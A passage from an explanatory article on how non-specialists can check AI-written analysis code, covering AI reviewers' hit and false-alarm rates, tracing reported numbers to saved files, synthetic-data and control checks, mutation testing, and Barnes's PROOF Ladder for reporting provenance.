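The results also depended on how Dong described the task. For the results in the table, Dong told the reviewer which step the code was supposed to carry out. When the task description opened with the whole research problem instead, the reviewer flagged 69% of the correct solutions across eight readings, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. A non-specialist who pastes in a script and a general question could easily get a similarly large number of objections.

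The same reviewer did worse on short general-purpose programs that had passed one set of tests and failed another. Eight readings found 30% of the faulty programs and flagged 16% of the correct ones. Reviewers from three model families missed 57 faulty programs altogether. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the written instructions did not determine the right answer. A second AI would have the same trouble with Alex's question, because neither the code nor the request shows that he meant products rather than units.

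Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well AI reviewers find real ones. Dong cites one study in which AI reviewers almost always found planted flaws in statistical scripts but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts. In another, the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. The two studies used different material, but the gap is a reason to give little weight to the result of three out of three.

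### Tracing every number to a file

Some teams combine AI review with automatic checks. *Stranded Credentials* (2026), an analysis of data science competitions on the website Kaggle, reports using both. Its program stops if the data fail certain integrity checks, each stage of the analysis went through an independent code review for faults, and every reported number traces to a saved results file.

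Dong tested this kind of tracing on 74 faulty reports. The automatic check caught all 49 in which the report, the results file and the run log did not fully match, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong number. The check would also miss the clinician's mean of 0 for this reason.

The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, although two of its objections relied on wrong calculations. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be clean. Dong read those 12 one by one and found that eight had been flagged for real defects that had got into the test material by accident.

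The AI reviewer missed all 20 data tables that contained duplicated rows, which a computer can find by counting. It did better on errors that depended on what the numbers meant. In one table, it flagged 1.6 as an impossible average radius for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. Someone had converted only the average to a different unit. Simple rules written from the data's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables, the AI flagged 65, and the two together flagged 112. Repeated patients should therefore be checked with a rule, and a user shouldn't assume that an AI reviewer has found them.

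### Whether a second AI helps a non-specialist

Dong's tests had no human participants. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned non-specialists to use an AI reviewer for analysis code and counted the errors they found. The small MUSE experiment came closest. Novices did much better with summaries and automatic warnings than with raw logs, but the summaries may have helped more than the warnings. In the *PNAS* trial, trained researchers with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than those without it, though they used ChatGPT as it was in 2024.

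An AI reviewer's findings also need checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, including some reviews for which an AI had read the researchers' code. One scientist commented that checking code would take too much time to do regularly. Rather than go through the code to verify a claim by Gemini 3.0, another asked Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that the claim was correct.

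If experts do this, non-specialists surely will too. Asking a model from a different company is better than asking the same one twice, but different models can misread something in the same way. It would be safer to ask the reviewer for evidence that a person can judge. A clinician would find it hard to assess the warning "The merge may duplicate records" but could readily assess a table with six rows for four patients.

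### Checks that need little code reading

A user can learn a lot about a script by running it on data whose answer they already know. In *4 tests before you trust vibe-coded results*, Tang (2026) advises laboratory biologists to treat AI-written code like an experiment. The table combines this advice with checks from Third Bit.

| Check | What the user does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row counts and known totals | Confirms that the parts add up to the whole | 152 Adelie, 124 Gentoo and 68 Chinstrap penguins should make 344 rows |
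| Positive and negative controls | Looks for something that must appear and something that must not | In samples from women, the gene XIST should be active and genes on the Y chromosome nearly silent |
| Synthetic data | Runs the code on invented data with a known answer | Numbers drawn around a true mean of 50 should average about 50 |
| Deliberately broken input | Supplies an empty file, or text in place of numbers | The code should stop with an error message |
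| An established tool | Does part of the job in trusted software | Count the cells in the same images with ImageJ |

Tang used a positive control to catch an error in a script that Claude Code had written to highlight genes in a plot. The script ran without an error message but used the wrong identifier for one gene. Tang noticed because that gene should have been highly active but did not appear where it belonged.

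The clinician could find the faulty join with synthetic data, but only if her invented patients differ both in their change and in their number of visits. If every patient changed by −10, the average is −10 even when some are counted several times, and the code passes. Suppose instead that two patients have a change of 0 and one visit each, and a third has a change of +30 and four visits. The right average is 10, but the faulty code returns 20 because the third patient fills four of the six rows.

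She could also use a negative control, a change to the data that should make no difference to the result. Adding another visit for the fourth patient to the real data shouldn't affect the average change per patient. With the correct code, the average stays at −5, but with the faulty join it moves from 0 to about +1.4. She doesn't need to know the correct average to run this check, only that it shouldn't move.

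It is important that she works out the expected answer herself before running the code, because an agent that has misread the question will probably invent data that fit the misreading. The same check, done by hand, would have caught Alex's error, since his code would have returned 5 instead of 2 for a list of two returned products, one of them bought four times. It would not catch an omission such as the missing holidays unless the user thought to include a holiday in the data.

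Running a script on broken input takes only a minute or two and tests whether the script hides errors. Programs often contain instructions for handling errors, and careless instructions let the program continue with missing or meaningless values. *AIRA* (2026) compared 955 code files attributed to AI with 955 written by people. An automatic scanner found 263 failures in error handling in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The files were general software, and the scanner's findings are not confirmed bugs.

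Neither Tang nor Third Bit gives a detection rate for these checks, so the case for them is based on reasoning and examples. Tang thinks users still need a grounding in programming and statistics. That requirement may be too strict for someone who only wants to count patients, but it is probably right for anyone who has to decide what a good control would be.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Checks can be faulty too. Programmers usually save them as unit tests, short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Passing shows that the code gives the expected results in the cases tested, but wrong code might also pass. This is a particular worry when the same agent writes both the code and the tests.

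Barnes therefore recommends breaking the code deliberately, for example by changing `<` to `>`, and confirming that at least one test fails. If every test still passes, the tests do not properly cover the changed line. Barnes calls this falsification testing, but programmers have long called it mutation testing.

This could have helped in the eye study, where Claude's scripts used `>` but the eligibility rule required `>=`. If the unit tests had included no eye exactly on the boundary, an agent that swapped the two symbols would have found that the tests passed either way, and could then have asked a clinician which was right. However, some deliberate changes don't affect any result, so a test that still passes after a change doesn't always indicate a problem.

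Barnes used this method to build vaibify, a program for managing AI-assisted research. Agents wrote all of its roughly 200,000 lines, and Barnes never opened a source file. The browser interface is in JavaScript, which Barnes does not know. More than 16,000 unit tests cover about 95% of the Python code, and more than 3,100 deliberate breakages check whether the tests catch errors. The breakages alone take over an hour to run, and according to Barnes they regularly expose errors that the other tests missed.

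This is encouraging for people who can't read the code, but it is a single case without a comparison. Barnes says the program "mostly works", but a number in a medical paper has to meet a higher standard. The program also took thousands of prompts from an experienced scientific programmer. And a wrong regression coefficient is harder to notice than a button that does nothing, because it looks like a correct one.

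### Barnes's ladder

Barnes also proposes the PROOF Ladder, a scale for reporting how closely researchers controlled an AI-assisted analysis. PROOF stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability.

| Level | What the researchers have done |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Self-consistent | Kept the code and data under version control, with passing tests for nearly all of the code |
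| 2. Published | Released the data and declared how they used AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Published instructions for getting the same results, and followed them successfully themselves |
| 4. Traceable | Published the full history back to the raw data, including every prompt and what people did without AI |
| 5. Regenerated | Rebuilt the analysis with a different AI agent and got results within limits set beforehand |
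| 6. Attested | Had independent researchers publicly confirm that they regenerated the results with several agents |

The ladder certifies a result's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it on the way. Barnes says it does not certify accuracy. Even at Level 6, the observations may be corrupt, the researchers may have misunderstood the problem, or several agents may have introduced the same bug.

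The clinician's faulty join could easily reach Level 3. Vaibify's numerical tests compare each output with a stored standard, so if someone stores 0 as the standard, every later run that outputs 0 will pass. Vaibify also requires the researcher to approve each step as accurate, but does not specify what to check first. Publishing the prompts at Level 4 would let outsiders inspect more of the work, but would not ensure that they do.

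Level 5 is the first level likely to reveal the error in the join, because a different agent writes new code and might average over patients. This makes it more informative than rerunning the script, like the reconstructions by Kohler and colleagues. It would miss the error if the second agent made the same mistake, or if the limits were wide enough to include both −5 and 0.

*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes running the published code in a protected part of a computer's processor, which can prove that the run took place as claimed. An AI would then check whether the code matches the stated method. The proof does not show whether the method is right, and the paper describes AI audits as too unreliable to replace expert review.

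Reaching higher levels of the ladder takes work, and vaibify itself supports only the first three. Barnes leaves open whether verifying an analysis run by AI agents takes more effort than doing the whole analysis without them.
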